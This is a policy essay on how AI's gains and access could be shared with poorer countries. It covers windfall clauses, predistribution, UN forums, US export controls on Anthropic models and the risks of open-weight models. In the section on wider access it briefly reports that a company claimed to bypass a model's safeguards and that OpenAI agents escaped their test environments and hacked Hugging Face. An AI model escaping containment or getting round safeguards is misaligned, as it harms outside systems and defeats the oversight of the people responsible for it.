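Predistribution means spreading ownership, skills and bargaining power before a few companies have earned the wealth, rather than sharing it afterward through a dividend. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue for it in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. They object to relying on the Windfall Clause mainly because it applies only once a company has become enormously powerful, when it might be able to overturn or ignore its contract. They also doubt that governments would let a company get so large. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue equal to about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and the US government broke it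 up.

However, Huang and Manning understate how much the clause would raise. They write that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of its profits. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, it would give away 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits, or roughly $2.2 trillion a year at present. Huang and Manning's worry about power doesn't depend on this mistake, since a company that rich might refuse to pay at either rate.

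They suggest investing in internet connections, sharing computing power between countries and making new models work in more languages before release. They would also like more people to own part of an AI company. Anthropic's stock market listing helped somewhat, but at the offer price a single share cost about half the monthly earnings of the women in WageIndicator's survey of Kenyan data workers. Developers could widen ownership further by paying labellers partly in shares, as they already pay their engineers.

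No single body would run all of this. Governments and developers would have to pay for most of it, and Huang and Manning want the intended beneficiaries to lead the design. The approach would make Malawi less dependent on a company keeping its promise in 2040, because its engineers would keep their skills if a donor left. But companies and rich governments would have to give up money and market power now, and they have no obvious reason to prefer that to paying later. Some of the poorest people might also gain little, and a subsistence farmer would probably prefer $1 a day to a share in an international computing cluster.

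### AI built with and for poorer countries

Even people with cash and cheap chatbots may find that nobody has built AI for their most important problems. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian action and development at UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, calls such AI "pro-development AI". A company with a drug-discovery AI might never use it on diseases found mainly in poor countries, for the same reasons that drug companies have long neglected them. Cheaper products don't solve everything either. Klinova points out that smartphones are now common even in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation.

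Klinova's approach starts with a problem rather than AI. In many poor countries, much of the workforce is in small, informal businesses, where an assistant designed for office work may not help much. A developer would first have to find out what limits a street trader's or phone repairer's work, then measure whether the new tool helps them get more done. People with first-hand knowledge of the problem would design and own the tool. Sometimes the solution would not involve AI, such as the ambulance fuel that the midwives in Malawi might have chosen.

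To organise this, Klinova suggests a large international platform that would identify shared needs and direct money, engineers, computing power and data towards them. The UN lab has been testing a small version called DISHA, which brings together technology companies, philanthropies, universities and aid organisations.

A platform like this should make distant donors less likely to misjudge what people need. But the partners who supply the money and computing power could still choose which problems come first. How much say local people had would depend on whether they helped choose the projects or only tested the results.

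Klinova accepts that if AI becomes able to do nearly every task, poor countries will need access and money more than specially built capabilities. Better general models may already make some narrow ones unnecessary, though somebody would still have to pay to adapt the general models to rural clinics.

### Access tied to safety

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills while preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. The 19 researchers, led from Oxford, also set out what countries would need to have in place to benefit.

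In a hypothetical case, Malawi's health ministry might get an advanced model for its hospitals if it agreed to keep records of how the model was used and block requests for help with making pathogens. This would be more predictable than waiting for a company's goodwill, but it would give considerable power to whoever decided that Malawi was ready. If that were a committee of American and British officials, the ministry's access might still depend on people far from Malawi.

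The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes more concrete mechanisms from a workshop with experts from richer and poorer countries. One is a public AI service modelled on India's digital payment system. Indian supercomputers could host models in many languages, and other governments would get staff training and credits to use them. That would move some control from California to India, but not necessarily to countries such as Malawi.

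Another idea is a regular review of AI's benefits and harms in poorer countries, led by people from those countries, which would give them more influence over what donors count as success. The initiative also recommends patent pools, in which patent owners license their patents together on easier terms. Patent pools helped make HIV drugs affordable, but they would probably matter less for AI, where the bigger obstacles are secret models and the cost of running them.

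### Local control before transfers

Many campaign groups in the Global South care more about changing who controls the AI industry than about improving what companies give away. In *AI Governance from the South*, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) of IT for Change, an Indian research and campaign organisation, summarise a February 2026 meeting in New Delhi. Most of the nearly 50 participants came from Global South campaign groups. They set out "baselines", conditions that every AI system should meet, and "redlines", which mark when a system or the way a company makes it becomes unacceptable.

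Under these rules, governments would keep the power to set the terms on which companies use essential digital infrastructure. Ministries buying AI would have to favour deals that built local skills and avoid ones that left them dependent on a few foreign firms. Changes to trade and tax rules would give countries whose workers help make AI a fairer share of its value.

Developers would also share their contractors' legal liability for mistreating workers. This would defeat Meta's main defence in Kenya, that it never employed the moderators who are suing. But Shobhit S. and Sanjay also note that Meta moved moderation work to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits. If only one country adopted the rule, developers might move the jobs to another.

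The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network that includes IT for Change, made further demands with the Global South Alliance in July 2026. According to Lean, they want a public computing facility in which a central hub coordinates research centres open to scientists from developing countries. They also want communities to have rights over how others reuse their data. They argue that all countries share responsibility for AI but richer ones should do more, a principle borrowed from climate negotiations.

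These proposals address domination more directly than a dividend or a grant does. But they rely on governments to enforce them, including some that many of their own citizens distrust. They would also have limited reach. One redline would prohibit AI that causes large-scale job losses unless somebody had assessed the effects and protected the workers. The Philippines could apply this to a bank in Manila, but not to an American retailer that stopped using a Philippine call centre.

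Patients could also die if a clinic had to wait five years for a local alternative to a good foreign tool. A government could reduce that risk by buying the foreign tool now and requiring the supplier to train local engineers and make the clinic's data easy to move.

### What governments have agreed

In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The summit also produced a platform for copying successful projects and a charter to promote access to basic AI resources.

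AI companies committed there to improve understanding of how people use AI and to strengthen tests of how well it works in different languages and cultures. These tests could help Chichewa speakers, but neither commitment requires a company to share money, lower a price or give anyone a vote. Companies would report their own progress through a voluntary system.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Delegations from 163 countries attended (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*), making it far more representative than any company's board. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported "emerging convergence" on the need to build countries' capacity, "not access alone" (the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). But the Dialogue was a forum for discussion rather than negotiation, and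 the co-chairs did not announce any binding commitment to share benefits.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 1,500 written submissions received before the Dialogue met, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

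The UN still has no fund to pay for this capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres called in New Delhi for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which would help every country acquire a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre was still asking governments to establish the "proposed" fund. It remained a proposal in September, when the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed it at the General Assembly, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

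The target is only about 4% of the value of Anthropic's fund in November, so the developers could easily pay for it. Guterres's plans rely on voluntary contributions. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists options such as bonds that raise money against donors' future pledges, and debt relief for countries that invest in AI skills. Another option is to pay grants only when a project meets agreed targets. That might reassure donors, but recipients would gain little influence unless they helped set the targets. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria would be a useful model because recipients can block its decisions.

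### American and Chinese offers

The United States and China have moved faster than the UN, with offers that also serve their own interests. An American programme promotes exports of the full AI "stack", from chips to models. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Argentina, Chile and Panama. Its first call for projects offered three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. The system could help Panama's economy, but its main purpose is to protect supply chains.

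China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by the end of the Shanghai conference in July 2026. It will probably be based in Shanghai. At the same conference, China released an action plan covering computing, open AI and security, among other areas. Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to innovate together. Its members' say will depend on its voting rules and on who pays for it.

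China has been friendlier than the United States to UN discussions of AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) favour a system centred on the UN. An organisation in Shanghai could support such a system or compete with it.

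The rivalry between the United States and China has some advantages for poor countries. A minister in Accra with a Chinese offer can ask an American company for better terms. *Sharing the AI Windfall* examines how Washington could use money or monitored access to its best models to persuade other states to join a coalition on safe AI. The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and a state could accept the benefits without gaining much power.

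### How access becomes leverage

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls would apply to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign citizens inside it. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 entirely (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

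The embargo showed foreign governments that a letter from Washington could cut them off without warning, even though it doesn't seem to have been an attempt to coerce another country. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that even a short-term ban damages trust in American AI. He counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI.

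A government can use dependence on AI as leverage without cutting anyone off. Suppose Malawi's health ministry runs its drug orders and diagnostic advice on a single American model, and replacing it in a hurry would cost $40 million. The US government could demand anything the ministry would rather give up than pay $40 million, such as patients' data. If the ministry spent $3 million a year keeping a tested open model ready, switching might cost only $5 million, and the most anyone could extract would fall to about that amount.

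At the G7 summit that June, Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* warns that access would then become a privilege for Washington to grant. It isn't clear what a country would have to do to become trusted, or to stay trusted after an election.

Relying on China carries a similar risk. China restricted exports of rare earth minerals in 2025 during a trade dispute and could do the same with chips or cloud services. Its open models reduce this risk, but a university that downloads one would still depend on Chinese developers for newer versions.

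### Could wider access make everyone less safe?

There is a serious argument for restricting the most powerful models. If a model can help someone make a dangerous virus or attack a power grid, it matters little which country the user is in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI misuse in the Global South to biosafety failures there, which can also threaten rich countries. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing access needs careful rules against malicious use.

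Poor countries could suffer most from such misuse. In a pandemic, Malawi would have fewer hospital beds than rich countries and might again wait longer for a vaccine. Criminals who used AI to break into mobile payment accounts could wipe out the savings of families with no bank to compensate them. People in poor countries therefore have as much reason as Americans to want dangerous capabilities kept from people who would misuse them.

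Open models pose the hardest choice because a government can't take them away from anyone, whether a hospital or a terrorist. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that openness helps developing regions study and adapt AI, but recommends weighing this benefit against the extra risk from each release. That extra risk is what the new model adds to the risk from models people can already get. Releasing a model that is no more capable than last year's open ones may add very little.

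Restrictions on American models may also cause only a short delay. CEPA expects Chinese systems, many of which have fewer safeguards, to match Fable 5 within months. Even a few months could give hospitals and banks time to fix weaknesses in their software.

Some of the dangers come from developers themselves rather than from users abroad. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Cutting off foreign customers would not have prevented that. Countries that may be harmed by a developer's mistakes have a good claim to a say over the developer's safety as well as its profits. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that every state should have a chance to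 shape the rules. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

Much of what poor countries need carries little of this risk. A crop forecast or a maths tutor doesn't require a model that can find flaws in a bank's software. For more capable models, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* considers two kinds of access. Users could connect directly to the developer's servers, or the developer could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in another country to serve users there. Direct connection makes it easier to detect misuse and prevent theft of the model, but it also makes it easy to cut users off. A local operator would give the country more control but increase the risk of theft.

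Nuclear energy offers a possible compromise. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their usual supply, for example in a political dispute. To use it, they must comply with safeguards against making weapons. A licensed operator could similarly keep a copy of an AI model that clinics rely on and run it if the supplier cut them off. The model could be older or less powerful than the latest ones, but the supplier's government would still have to let the copy leave the country.
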